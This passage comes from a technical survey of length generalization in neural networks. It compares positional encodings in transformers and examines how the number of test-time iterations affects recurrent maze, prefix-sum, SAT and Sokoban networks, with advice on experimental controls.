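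On new instances of the training lengths, the networks scored at or near 100% in most tasks with every encoding. On longer instances, NoPE ranked best on average, and T5's table was the best explicit encoding. ALiBi ranked in the middle, while RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding did poorly. The study summarizes its results as average ranks, which show the order of the encodings but not the size of the differences. Writing out intermediate steps helped only with addition, so the choice of encoding still mattered.

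Huang and colleagues found the opposite order, with absolute encodings ahead of NoPE. They attribute the contradiction to the earlier comparison's use of test positions that never occurred in training, which put absolute encodings at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues trained on all the positions. They also point out that computing 1/t is a weaker ability than what a transformer can do with absolute encodings.

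Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how well a network handles new positions and longer instances together, whereas Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring how well it handles longer instances alone. Testing whether a network has learned a procedure requires the second kind of setup.

A side experiment by Kazemnejad and colleagues suggests the same. They trained three larger models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on program code in stretches of 1,024 tokens. When they fine-tuned these models on the study's original tasks, preliminary results showed identical performance for RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE. The task instances were much shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the models had already trained on all the positions involved.

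For ordinary text and code, the evidence favours NoPE over RoPE beyond the training length, but NoPE does not solve the problem. The large RoPE model's prediction error rose sharply beyond 1,024 tokens, while the NoPE and ALiBi models avoided this increase up to almost twice that length. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports similar findings for language models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. NoPE matched RoPE within that length and had smaller errors beyond it, but still failed eventually.

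Scores on long texts are weak evidence about what procedure a model has learned. Most words can be predicted from nearby words, so a model can score well without using distant ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite work that reproduced ALiBi's results on long texts by hiding all tokens outside a fixed window.

### Randomized positions

In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) train transformers on high position numbers without long inputs. They choose a maximum position L well above any length they plan to test. For a training sequence of n tokens, they draw n different numbers from 1 to L, sort them and use them as positions. Five tokens might get the positions 112, 480, 733, 1,509 and 1,940. Like the random ordered indices for graphs, these numbers convey only the order of the tokens.

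They trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens with L = 2,048 and tested at lengths from 41 to 500. The study covers 15 tasks and applies random numbering to several existing encodings, including the sinusoidal one, RoPE and ALiBi. For seven of the tasks, the table shows the best option without random numbering and the best randomized encoding. Scores are percentages averaged over all test lengths.

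| Task | Guessing | Best standard | Best randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a repeated string | 50 | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 50 | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Duplicate a string | 50 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Bucket sort | 20 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Parity | 50 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Binary multiplication | 50 | 52.2 | 52.1 |

The average gain over all 15 tasks is 12 percentage points. Each score comes from the best of 30 training runs, so it shows the best result found rather than the typical one. The scores must be per-symbol accuracies, because random guessing would almost never reverse a whole string of 100 symbols. A network could therefore score 75% on duplicating strings without getting any string entirely right.

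The way positions are numbered can by itself cause much of a failure on string tasks. With the ordinary sinusoidal encoding, the networks scored 50.6% on reversing a string, no better than guessing. Random numbering raised this to 75.6% with the same architecture and training lengths. Parity and multiplication stayed near 50% under every encoding, so the failures on those two tasks must have at least one other cause.

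NoPE did no better than guessing on most of these tasks, although it ranked first in the other 2023 comparison. Ruoss and colleagues used an encoder-only transformer, in which every token attends to every other, so without a positional encoding nothing in the network indicates order. NoPE did relatively well on cycle navigation, where the order of the moves does not affect the final position, scoring 61.9% compared with 26.3% for the sinusoidal encoding. When a task does not depend on order, a positional encoding only adds something that changes with length.

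With random numbering, the gaps between position numbers still depend on the length of the sequence. With L = 2,048, the numbers of neighbouring tokens differ by about 50 on average in a 40-token sequence, but by only about 4 in a 500-token sequence. Gaps of 4 or less make up about 8% of those in a 40-token sequence, so they do occur in training, but a long sequence consists largely of them. The experimenter must also fix L in advance, and the method cannot number an input with more than L tokens.

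### Random Float Sampling

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, remove that upper limit by using fractions instead of whole numbers. In training, Random Float Sampling uses sorted random numbers between 0 and 1 as positions. In testing it spaces the tokens evenly, and token i in an input of n tokens gets the position

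(2i − 1) / (2n)

The method divides each position by the input length and multiplies the result by 1,000, so any number of tokens fits into the same range. Neighbouring tokens are 50 apart in an input of 20 tokens and 25 apart in an input of 40. If the input is shorter than the training sequences, the method divides by the training length instead, so that the gaps do not become unusually wide.

The researchers followed the setup of Kazemnejad and colleagues, using three seeds and measuring exact-match accuracy (the share of outputs that are entirely correct). On a copying task with training lengths up to 20, a sinusoidal network with Random Float Sampling still got roughly 80% of the outputs right at twice the training length, while NoPE got about 20% right at one and a half times the training length. Accuracy still declined as the inputs grew, but across the tasks, Random Float Sampling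 with sinusoidal encoding or RoPE did at least as well as NoPE. The gains were smaller with ALiBi, and on addition a method that compresses ordinary positions into the trained range did slightly better.

One of their side experiments isolates the effect of position values better than any comparison between encodings. With RoPE on the copying task, the standard method scored 83.7% on unseen lengths. The researchers then drew the training positions from a bell curve, which makes positions near both ends of the range rare. Accuracy fell to zero when they tested with evenly spaced positions as before, but was 81.9% when they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve.

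Both cases used the same training recipe and differed only in how the test inputs were numbered. An experimenter who had run only the first test would have concluded that the network could not copy longer sequences at all. A network can therefore score zero on longer inputs even when its procedure works on more than 80% of them.

### Familiar positions at unfamiliar distances

Even when training has covered every position, a longer instance may require the network to connect tokens that are farther apart than any it had to connect in training. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates this problem from that of new positions by fixing the input length at 256 tokens. The network has to copy a block of ten random tokens after a delay, which was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in the tests.

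All the encodings tested worked well within the trained range. Outside it, NoPE usually did best and RoPE did worst. New positions or rotation angles cannot explain RoPE's failure, because every training input contained tokens up to 255 places apart. The network had learned to fetch tokens only from the distances that the task required in training.

As the range of delays in the training data widened in steps from 0–5 to 0–50, total accuracy beyond the trained range rose, but its ratio to accuracy within the range fell. NoPE broke down in small models, some of which could not learn the delays in the training data, whereas ALiBi and RoPE were more stable. The main results show the best of five runs for each encoding, although the differences between runs were minor.

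These findings imply that random starting positions have limited benefit. Starting each short training instance at a random place in a long window trains every position, but the distances within the instance stay short. Random numbering also increases the numerical distances, which may be one reason it helps with tasks such as reversing a string.

### Small errors that grow with position

A network can also use positions correctly and still fail because its weights are slightly off. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) measure how precise the weights must be for a given task. Their exact-solution volume is the share of weight settings within a fixed range that solve the task on every input of length n. If this share shrinks quickly as n grows, most settings that work on short inputs fail on long ones.

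They apply this to single-layer transformers and four tasks on strings of zeros and ones. The share stays roughly constant as the string length n grows when the task is to report the first symbol. It shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n) for deciding whether ones are in the majority. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n³ for reporting the symbol at a requested position k, so making the string ten times as long leaves about a thousandth of the solutions. It is zero for parity once the string is long enough compared with the width of the network.

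The lookup task shows where the precision goes. To retrieve symbol k, attention needs a score that peaks at position k, such as −(j − k)² for position j. The network receives j and j² as its positional encoding, from which it can build this score up to a constant. Its trained weights will not be exact, though. For a token Δ places after k, the difference from the score at k is

Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

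where χ, ℓ, φ and δ depend on the weights. In a perfect solution the first three are zero and δ is negative, so every other position scores lower than k.

Now suppose that δ = −1 and ℓ = 0.01, with the other two at zero. At k = 50, the right token still wins, scoring 0.5 higher than the next one. At k = 100, the two scores are equal. At k = 500, the score peaks two to three places too late, so the lookup fails in a string of 500 symbols even though the same error is harmless in a string of 50.

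Zhu and Chiang trained on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested on strings of 511, with 20 random seeds per task. They chose which version of each network to test without using any strings longer than 51 symbols. They multiplied attention scores by log n, which counteracts the tendency of attention to spread more thinly as the number of tokens grows. The table gives the average accuracy at length 511, where guessing scores 50%.

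| Task | No encoding | Sine and cosine of j | j and j² | j and j², with limited growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol | 51.1 | 55.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Majority | 82.6 | 87.5 | not reported | 92.7 |
| Symbol at position k | 51.9 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 85.1 |

The last column comes from capping the part of the query that multiplies j², a change that follows from the formula. The cap stops the error proportional to k² from growing. The share of exact solutions then shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and accuracy on the lookup task rises from about 60% to 85%. Both versions had the same initial weights and training data. Across 100 uncapped networks, larger χ and ℓ also went with lower accuracy on unseen lengths.

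The low score for the first symbol with sine and cosine probably has a simpler explanation. The two values nearly repeat every 44 positions, because 44 radians is very close to seven full turns. Positions 45, 89 and 133 therefore look nearly the same as position 1, so an encoding with one frequency cannot single out the first symbol in a long string.

The volume of exact solutions does not always predict accuracy. For the majority task, this volume shrinks much faster with the sine and cosine encoding than with no encoding, yet accuracy was about the same. Training does not pick weights at random from a fixed range, so solutions that occupy a small volume may not be hard to find. The theory also covers only single-layer networks, and deeper ones may locate positions in other ways.

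### Encodings that do part of the work

To add two numbers, a network has to match digits of the same place, units with units and tens with tens. The longer the numbers are, the farther apart these digits are. The two units digits are three tokens apart in 12 + 34, but 61 tokens apart in a sum of two 60-digit numbers. A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has never had to match digits that far apart.

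An encoding designed for arithmetic can remove this difficulty by labeling each digit with its place in the number. The units digits of both numbers get the label 1, the tens digits get the label 2, and so on. Abacus embeddings do this, and *Position Coupling* (2024) also uses the task's structure to assign positions. The network then only needs to find equal labels, however long the numbers are. Longer numbers still need labels that shorter ones don't use, so training has to cover those labels, for example by starting the labels at a random value in each instance.

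Critics can object that such a network has not learned long addition, because a program lines up the digits before the network starts, and lining them up is a substantial part of the method that schoolchildren learn. The designer also had to know the algorithm to choose the labels, so part of the credit belongs to the designer if the network succeeds on much longer sums. This kind of encoding would not be available for a task whose algorithm nobody knows, so success with it is poor evidence that transformers can discover general procedures.

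Defenders of encodings that align the digits can reply that no input format is neutral. A maze picture places neighbouring cells next to each other, and a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels from the start. Graph networks with minimum pooling already contain most of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, and researchers treat this as a reasonable design choice. Writing a sum as a single row of tokens makes the digits harder to align than on paper, where they stand in columns. Removing the alignment problem gives a cleaner test of whether a network can learn to add digits and pass on carries over a long chain.

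The two positions are compatible if the claim is specific. Passing a test with place labels is evidence that the network learned to add aligned digits and handle carries at lengths beyond those in training, but not that it learned to align the digits. Help from the designer also does not guarantee success. In Zhu and Chiang's lookup experiment, the network with j and j² followed a construction made for looking up positions, but it scored only about 60% on long strings.

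To test how much the network relies on the labels to align digits, an experimenter can shift the second number's labels by one place and leave the digits unchanged. If the network answers 12 + 34 with 352, which is 12 + 340, it aligns the digits entirely by their labels. If it still answers 46, it must have another way to find the units digits. It also helps to train the same network with an encoding that conveys only order, such as randomized positions, and report both scores.

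### Finding out whether positions cause the failure

When a network fails on long instances, the first control is to place short instances at late positions. If training used positions 1 to 20 and the network fails on instances of 40 tokens, the experimenter numbers new 20-token instances from 21 to 40. A clear drop in accuracy must come from the positions. The reverse control gives long instances only trained positions. This requires either an encoding that allows it, such as Random Float Sampling, or training with random starting positions.

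| Short instance at late positions | Long instance at trained positions | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Unfamiliar positions |
| Succeeds | Fails | Greater length, including longer distances |
| Fails | Fails | Positions and at least one other cause |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The combination, such as small position errors that add up |

Renumbering works only for encodings that depend on absolute positions. RoPE, ALiBi and T5's table use only distances, so adding 20 to every position leaves all the attention scores unchanged. A network with one of these encodings will pass the first control automatically, so passing is uninformative. The experimenter should instead stretch the distances, for example by inserting neutral filler between the two halves of a short instance. NoPE has no position numbers to change, so filler has to go before the instance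 as well. Some training instances should contain filler, because it would otherwise be unfamiliar to the network.

The second step is to repeat the whole experiment under several encodings. A reasonable minimum for a decoder-only transformer is RoPE, NoPE and one randomized encoding. A failure under only one of them is a finding about that encoding, not about what transformers can learn from these instances. A pass under only one shows that a transformer with that encoding can succeed, but it does not justify a general claim about transformers. Few combinations of model size and encoding solved the token lookup in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, so the same caution applies there.

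If the network fails under every encoding, positions are a less likely explanation, but the training settings may still be responsible. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) reports on language models with 400 million weights, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens with the same positional encoding throughout. With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then collapsed. Without it, performance peaked at about 44,000 steps, and the score on a test of long-text retrieval was 55% higher. Dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training, reduced the decline considerably.

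These models retrieved information from text and did not carry out algorithms, so the results may not hold for sums or mazes. But they show that two experimenters testing the same encoding could reach opposite conclusions because one trained for longer. A comparison of encodings should therefore use the same training settings for every encoding, test each network at several points during training, and include at least two model sizes, since NoPE can look best in a large model and worst in a small one.

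## Giving the network enough computation on larger instances

A network can carry out the right procedure and still fail on a large instance because it stops too early. Adding two 60-digit numbers by hand takes 60 column sums, and a person who has to stop after 20 will get the answer wrong even if they know how to add. A failure is evidence that the network learned the wrong procedure only if the network ran for long enough.

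### How many steps a larger instance needs

The maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues compute f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x))), where the input part p is a single convolutional layer, the block r runs m times, and the output part h has three layers. In the earlier design of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the block has four layers, so the network is 4m + 4 layers deep. The final design of Bansal and colleagues adds a fifth layer to the block, which makes the depth 5m + 4.

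Each layer combines a position only with its immediate neighbours, so information moves at most one position per layer. In the prefix-sum task, the last output bit depends on every input bit, and in a 512-bit string the first bit is 511 places from the last. A network with five layers per block needs at least 102 iterations to cover that distance. With the 30 iterations used in training, the network is 154 layers deep, so its last output bit can only be a guess, however good its procedure is.

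Solving a maze takes more computation than carrying information from one side to the other. The pictures of 201×201 mazes have 166,464 pixels, or 408 to a side, so each square of the maze is about two pixels wide. At that scale, a 59×59 maze is roughly 120 pixels wide, and 154 layers are enough to carry information across it. But accuracy on 59×59 mazes peaked only after almost 1,000 iterations.

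This is probably because a network that repeats a local rule has to follow the corridors. A path through all 900 cells of a 59×59 maze would have 899 steps of about four pixels each, so following it at five pixels per iteration would take about 720 iterations. Few mazes contain such a long path, but the estimate shows why the number of iterations should grow with the possible length of the corridors rather than the width of the picture.

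### Fixed depth and extra iterations

A feed-forward network's number of layers is fixed in training, so a large enough instance will require more computation than the network can perform. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared feed-forward and recurrent networks by training both on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and testing them on 10,000 mazes of size 13×13. With 44 layers each, the recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the feed-forward networks solved 22.5%.

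That is a modest advantage, and extra iterations made a much larger difference. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations (84 layers) solved about half of the 13×13 mazes when they ran for 20 iterations at test time. With five more iterations and no other change, the same networks solved over 70%.

Too little depth can make a network fail, but adding layers before training does not fix the problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on prefix sums by training feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers on 32-bit strings. All of them fitted the training data, but the best result was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and the deepest networks achieved neither. Recurrent networks with extra iterations reached more than 90%. Extra iterations help more because they reuse a step that already works, whereas each added layer has its own weights, fitted only to short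 strings.

Another experiment used dilated filters, which skip pixels so that information travels farther per layer without any new weights. With 36 layers, this raised the accuracy of the recurrent networks on 13×13 mazes from 23.0% to 50.5%, and that of the feed-forward networks from 17.7% to 26.5%. Limited reach had evidently caused some of the failures in both kinds of network, but the recurrent networks gained about three times as much from the wider reach.

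### Overthinking

Extra iterations help only if the network keeps a correct answer once it has one. In one maze that Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted, the output was correct for two iterations, and then a few pixels flipped. Bansal and colleagues call this deterioration overthinking. When they ran the earlier design on 13×13 mazes, accuracy peaked at 85.6% after 40 iterations and then fell sharply. This design also deteriorated on strings shorter than those in training, so instance size alone does not explain overthinking.

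The earlier design has two weaknesses that could cause this. First, the network receives the maze only once, through p, and must then preserve it in its features. If every iteration distorts the features slightly, little of the maze may remain after a few hundred iterations. Second, training scores only the output after a fixed number of iterations. The network can therefore learn operations that produce a good output at iteration 30, without being trained to keep that output from getting worse at iteration 31.

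Bansal and colleagues designed a remedy for each weakness. The first, which they call recall, supplies the original maze again at every iteration. The block computes its new features from the old features φ and the input x together:

φ_new = r([φ, x])

The second is a change to training called progressive loss. For each batch, the training program does the following, where m is the maximum number of iterations:

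1. It draws a random number n from 0 to m − 1 and runs the network for n iterations without recording gradients (the signals that adjust the weights).
2. It draws a second number k from 1 to m − n and runs the network for k more iterations, starting from the features that the first run left behind.
3. It scores the result against the correct answer.
4. It also runs the network for m iterations from the beginning, scores that result, and adjusts the weights according to a weighted average of the two scores.

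The network therefore has to improve partial solutions from arbitrary points without relying on the number of iterations already run. The table shows the percentage of test instances solved after training on 9×9 mazes and 32-bit strings.

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes | 48 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent | 85.6 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
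| With progressive loss only | 86.1 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 11.3 |
| With recall only | 99.9 | 82.7 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| With both | 99.9 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

Recall matters most, since no network without it solved a single 59×59 maze. Progressive loss then raised accuracy on these mazes from 83% to 97% and made training more consistent, reducing the spread between networks from 15 percentage points to less than one. On 512-bit strings it hardly changed the final accuracy, but networks reached their peak with about half the iterations (237 instead of 466). The random starting point also helped, since accuracy on 512 bits was 90% instead of 97% when the researchers always set n to zero.

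The differences are much smaller on the easier tests. The plain recurrent network scored 94.6% on 48-bit strings, so an experimenter who tested only those would have had little reason to expect 0% at 512 bits.

The networks with both remedies also solved 74% of 100 mazes of size 201×201, using 2,000 iterations. Another 20 of these mazes had exactly one wrong pixel, and none had more than seven. A network that ran out of iterations would probably leave whole stretches of corridor unresolved, so these seem to be local errors that more iterations might not remove.

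Training a network to be fast reduced its accuracy on larger instances. The variant with a running-time penalty, which gave later iterations more weight in the loss, solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none at 59×59. On 512-bit strings, the same penalty reduced accuracy to 72%. Bansal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and do not explain the result. The penalty may favour shortcuts that save time on small instances but do not carry over to long runs.

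### Path independence

After 50 iterations on a 13×13 maze, Bansal and colleagues also replaced their networks' features with those from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze, and those with both remedies took about 29 iterations on average to do so. Networks without recall never recovered. The networks with recall also recovered when the researchers set all the features to zero.

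Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, turn this kind of recovery into a general property. A network is path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. Two simple update rules illustrate the difference:

x_new = x + 1

x_new = (x + 1)/2

Ten steps of the first rule lead from 0 to 10 and from 9 to 19, so the two values stay as far apart as they started. Ten steps of the second rule lead from 0 to 0.999 and from 9 to 1.008, and further steps bring both values closer to 1. A system of the second kind can correct errors made during the computation, and running it for longer than necessary does no harm.

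Path independence also explains why recall is necessary. Without recall, a network receives the maze only at the start, so if its final state did not depend on its starting state, it would give the same answer for every maze.

Anil and colleagues measure the property with an asymptotic alignment score. For two inputs A and B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on A and on B from the usual starting state, and record both final states.
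2. Run it on A again, starting from B's final state, and on B starting from A's.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two final states for A (which is 1 if they point in the same direction), do the same for B, and take the average.

A score of 1 means that the starting state made no difference to the direction of the final state. Since the score uses only a few alternative starting states, others might lead to a different final state. The researchers searched for such states with an optimization program, using 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

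| Network | Alignment score | Accuracy (%) | Score after attack | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Maze, path independent | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.7 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 100 |

The path-dependent maze network still solved 87% of the mazes from its usual starting state, so accuracy alone would not have shown how much the network depended on that state.

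Anil and colleagues trained many networks with different depths, learning rates and training methods. Those with high alignment scores were usually the ones that solved larger instances when they ran for longer. To test whether path independence causes the improvement, they retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in three ways. Starting half of the training runs from random noise raised both the alignment score and accuracy, and so did varying the number of iterations at random. Adding a penalty for alignment lowered both.

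These interventions make a causal link more plausible, but they do not change path independence alone. For example, training with noisy starting states also teaches a network to correct errors, which could itself help on long runs. Some networks trained with five layers performed poorly even on instances of the training size, but were perfect once they ran for many more iterations. A low score at the training budget can therefore also result from running the network for too few iterations.

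Alignment can be measured on a single instance without knowing the right answer, and on prefix sums it predicted quite well which answers were correct. But a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting state.

### States that never settle

Under the definition by Anil and colleagues, a path-independent network can settle into a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, or a limit cycle, in which the network keeps repeating the same sequence of states. They found a maze network that solved more than 99.9% of its test mazes while cycling. Bansal and colleagues thought that their own networks reached fixed points, because the changes between iterations shrank.

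Knutson and colleagues studied this in the strongest maze network of Bansal and colleagues, which Knutson's group calls DT-Net, and in PI-Net, a path-independent network from Anil and colleagues. For each of several maze sizes, they recorded the internal states from iteration 3,001 to iteration 3,400 on 100 mazes. DT-Net's state alternated between two points on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and on at least 88 mazes at every larger size up to 59×59. In some of the other cases, it alternated between two loops. It settled at a single point on 15 of the 9×9 mazes and on none of the larger ones.

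DT-Net did not always settle at a fixed point, but after 3,000 iterations it solved every test maze up to 99×99, as long as they were the same type as the training mazes. PI-Net always settled at a fixed point but made mistakes on mazes larger than 59×59. Settling at a fixed point was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

A cycling state can give a constant answer because the last part of the network, h, discards most of the information in the features, so many different states produce the same picture of the route. The output does not change as long as every state in the cycle produces the same picture.

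A stopping rule that waits for the difference between successive states to fall below a threshold will never trigger if the state alternates between two points, because that difference stays constant. Comparing the state with the one from two iterations earlier would catch a two-point cycle but not a more complicated one. Comparing outputs is more reliable, for instance by stopping when the output has not changed for 100 iterations. The waiting period should be longer for larger instances, since the output may stay the same for a while as information travels along a distant corridor.

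### NeuroSAT

Extra iterations help on logic problems as well as on pictures and bit strings. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a graph neural network called NeuroSAT on Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false". The problem is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true.

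The network has one node for each clause and two for each variable, representing "true" and "false". In each iteration, each clause node receives messages from the variable nodes in that clause, and each variable node then receives messages from its clauses and from the other node for the same variable. After the last iteration, the network computes a numerical vote for each variable node, and the average vote is its prediction of whether the problem is satisfiable.

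The training problems had 10 to 40 variables, and the network ran for 26 iterations on each. Its only feedback was whether the problem was satisfiable. The problems came in pairs that differed in a single place, one satisfiable and one not, so the network could not infer the answer from crude statistics such as the number of clauses.

NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new problems with 40 variables. When it predicted that a problem was satisfiable, the researchers could usually find a satisfying assignment by sorting the internal states of the variable nodes into two clusters. They recovered assignments for 70% of the satisfiable problems, although training had never included any.

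Problems with 200 variables have 2^160 times as many possible assignments as the largest training problems, which have 40 variables. NeuroSAT solved fewer than 10% of the satisfiable 200-variable problems with 26 iterations, the number used in training, and 25% with four times as many. That is still far from reliable, but testing only at the training budget would have missed more than half of the problems the network could solve. In another test, the researchers translated graph problems such as colouring into SAT. These had more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable problems, and the network solved 85% of the satisfiable ones with 512 iterations. Its better results here than on the 200-variable problems again show that size alone does not determine difficulty.

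More iterations can also help on instances no larger than those in training. *NSNet* (2022) reports that most of the SAT networks it compared, all trained with ten iterations, solved more problems when given more iterations, both at the training size and at larger sizes. An experimenter who finds that extra iterations help on large instances should therefore test the same iteration counts on small ones. If accuracy rises equally on both, the network was trained with too few iterations even for small instances, and the improvement is little evidence about the effect of size.

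SAT has a practical advantage over most other tasks because a simple program can check an assignment without knowing the solution in advance. NeuroSAT can therefore run until it finds a satisfying assignment, without being given any correct answers. But the check can't show that a problem is unsatisfiable. The network runs indefinitely on such problems, and an observer can't distinguish them from satisfiable problems that need more time.

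The number of iterations can vary from problem to problem at test time. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) notes that a fixed number is needed only in training, where the network processes many problems at once. The paper's training schedule starts with small problems and raises the number of iterations as it adds larger ones.

### Sokoban agents and thinking time

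In Sokoban, the amount of computation depends on how long the network runs before each move and how many moves it makes. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents by trial and error on 900,000 levels, each a 10×10 grid with four boxes. Their network, DRC(D, N), has a stack of D recurrent layers that runs N times before each move. DRC(3,3) thus applies nine layers in sequence per move, compared with one for DRC(1,1).

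When the researchers put seven boxes on grids of the same size, the success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1). An earlier network with a built-in planning component had lost 34% in the same test. The difference between the two DRC networks is consistent with the idea that levels with more boxes need more computation, but DRC(3,3) also has about 300,000 more weights, which could also explain the difference.

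In a second experiment, trained agents had to wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running on the unchanged picture, so that only the amount of computation changed. This raised the success rate by about 5% on levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network without convolutions did not benefit.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reproduced the gain in their own DRC(3,3). Six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but waiting more than 16 steps led to a slight drop, a mild form of overthinking. Levels with long solutions benefited most. On levels where the extra steps made a difference, the agent without them typically pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can make the rest of the level unsolvable.

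They also found that the agent gains planning time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle before a push that cannot be undone. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the planned box movements from the network's internal state. The plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. A strict limit on moves therefore also limits planning time. The researchers raised the standard limit of 120 moves to 1,000 for larger levels.

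The agent also couldn't process larger levels, because the layers that choose its move take in the whole 10×10 grid as a fixed-length list of numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with probes that read the next move from the convolutional part of the network, and the modified agent solved a level of 13×17 squares. A failure of the unmodified agent on that level would have shown only that its output layers have a fixed size. However, the probes are new components that the researchers trained, so the modified agent's success is evidence mainly about the part of the network that forms the plan.

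*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows examples of a DRC agent's internal plans on levels with five and six boxes. The plans still connected boxes with targets, as expected if the network repeats the same path-building process for each box.

The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues traced in 2025 may explain why long solutions take more time. The network lengthens its planned paths by applying the same filters repeatedly, and when a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. Both processes take iterations. The 40×40 level also required stronger path-extending weights, so more time alone was not enough.

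### Setting the budget

The experimenter should fix a rule for the number of iterations before looking at any test results. For tasks in which the work may grow in proportion to the number of cells or symbols, a simple rule is

test iterations = training iterations × (test size / training size)

For the networks of Bansal and colleagues, this rule gives 30 × 900/25 = 1,080 iterations for 59×59 mazes and 30 × 512/32 = 480 for 512-bit strings. Accuracy in their two versions with recall peaked earlier, after 984 and 999 iterations on the mazes and after 237 and 466 on the strings, so the rule would have allowed enough iterations without using the test results. For 201×201 mazes it gives about 12,000 iterations, six times as many as they used. Other tasks need other formulas. If the formula is in doubt, researchers can adjust it using instances of intermediate size, such as 13×13 mazes, that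 are not part of the final test.

A 59×59 maze has about 43 times as many squares as a 9×9 maze, and the rule gives it 36 times as many iterations, so each large maze takes roughly 1,500 times as much computation. Knutson and colleagues tested only 100 mazes per size because the largest ones took hours of computing time. It is better to test fewer instances than to reduce the number of iterations and be unable to interpret the failures.

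The experimenter should not use the correct answers to the test mazes to pick the best-scoring iteration and then report that score. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 50% at each of 20 iteration counts, and the experimenter tests it on 100 mazes. If the random errors at the 20 counts were independent, the best score would be about 59% on average. In practice, the inflation is usually smaller because successive outputs resemble one another. Choosing the best iteration separately for each maze inflates the score much more. A network that solved each maze at only one of 1,000 iterations would score 100%.

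The results of Bansal and colleagues in the table above are peaks of this kind, taken from the average accuracy curves. This does not undermine their main conclusion, because the curves for the networks with both remedies are almost flat after the peak, and a later iteration would have given nearly the same score. The networks that overthink benefit most from reporting the peak, and they still scored lower.

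Some rules choose the iteration separately for each instance, without using the correct answers. Schwarzschild and colleagues took the output from the iteration with the highest average confidence. This is legitimate if the experimenter adopts the rule in advance, but confidence may be misleading on instances far beyond the training range. For mazes, a program could stop the network as soon as its output forms an unbroken route from start to goal. In a perfect maze, any such route without side branches is correct. An experimenter who uses such a program should report the score with it next to the score at a fixed number of iterations.

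Besides the score at the chosen budget, a report should include a curve of accuracy against iterations for each instance size, because the shape of the curve helps explain failures. Doubling the number of iterations from one point to the next is enough, and the curve should extend to at least twice the chosen budget.

| Accuracy as iterations increase | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
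| Still rising at the largest budget | Too little computation | Run for longer before judging the procedure |
| Rises, then falls | Overthinking | Try recall or progressive loss, and report the decline |
| Levels off well below 100% | A flaw in the procedure or its execution | Examine the instances that fail |
| Stays at zero | Unclear | Check the minimum depth and try intermediate sizes |

PI-Net is an example of the third case. Its accuracy was the same after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations at every maze size, so a lack of iterations did not cause its mistakes on the largest mazes. It did not cause DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops either, since DT-Net's outputs stopped changing after 30 iterations. A feed-forward network has no curve of accuracy against iterations, and the closest substitute is to train several networks of different depths and report the accuracy of each.

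## Scoring, random seeds and the choice of checkpoint

Per-cell accuracy is the share of individual outputs (such as nodes, digits or pixels) that are correct, while exact-match accuracy is the share of instances in which every output is correct. The two can differ widely for the same set of outputs. When Mahdavi and colleagues enlarged the graphs for depth-first search from 16 to 32 nodes, the networks had a per-cell accuracy of 82% but an exact-match accuracy of only 4%.

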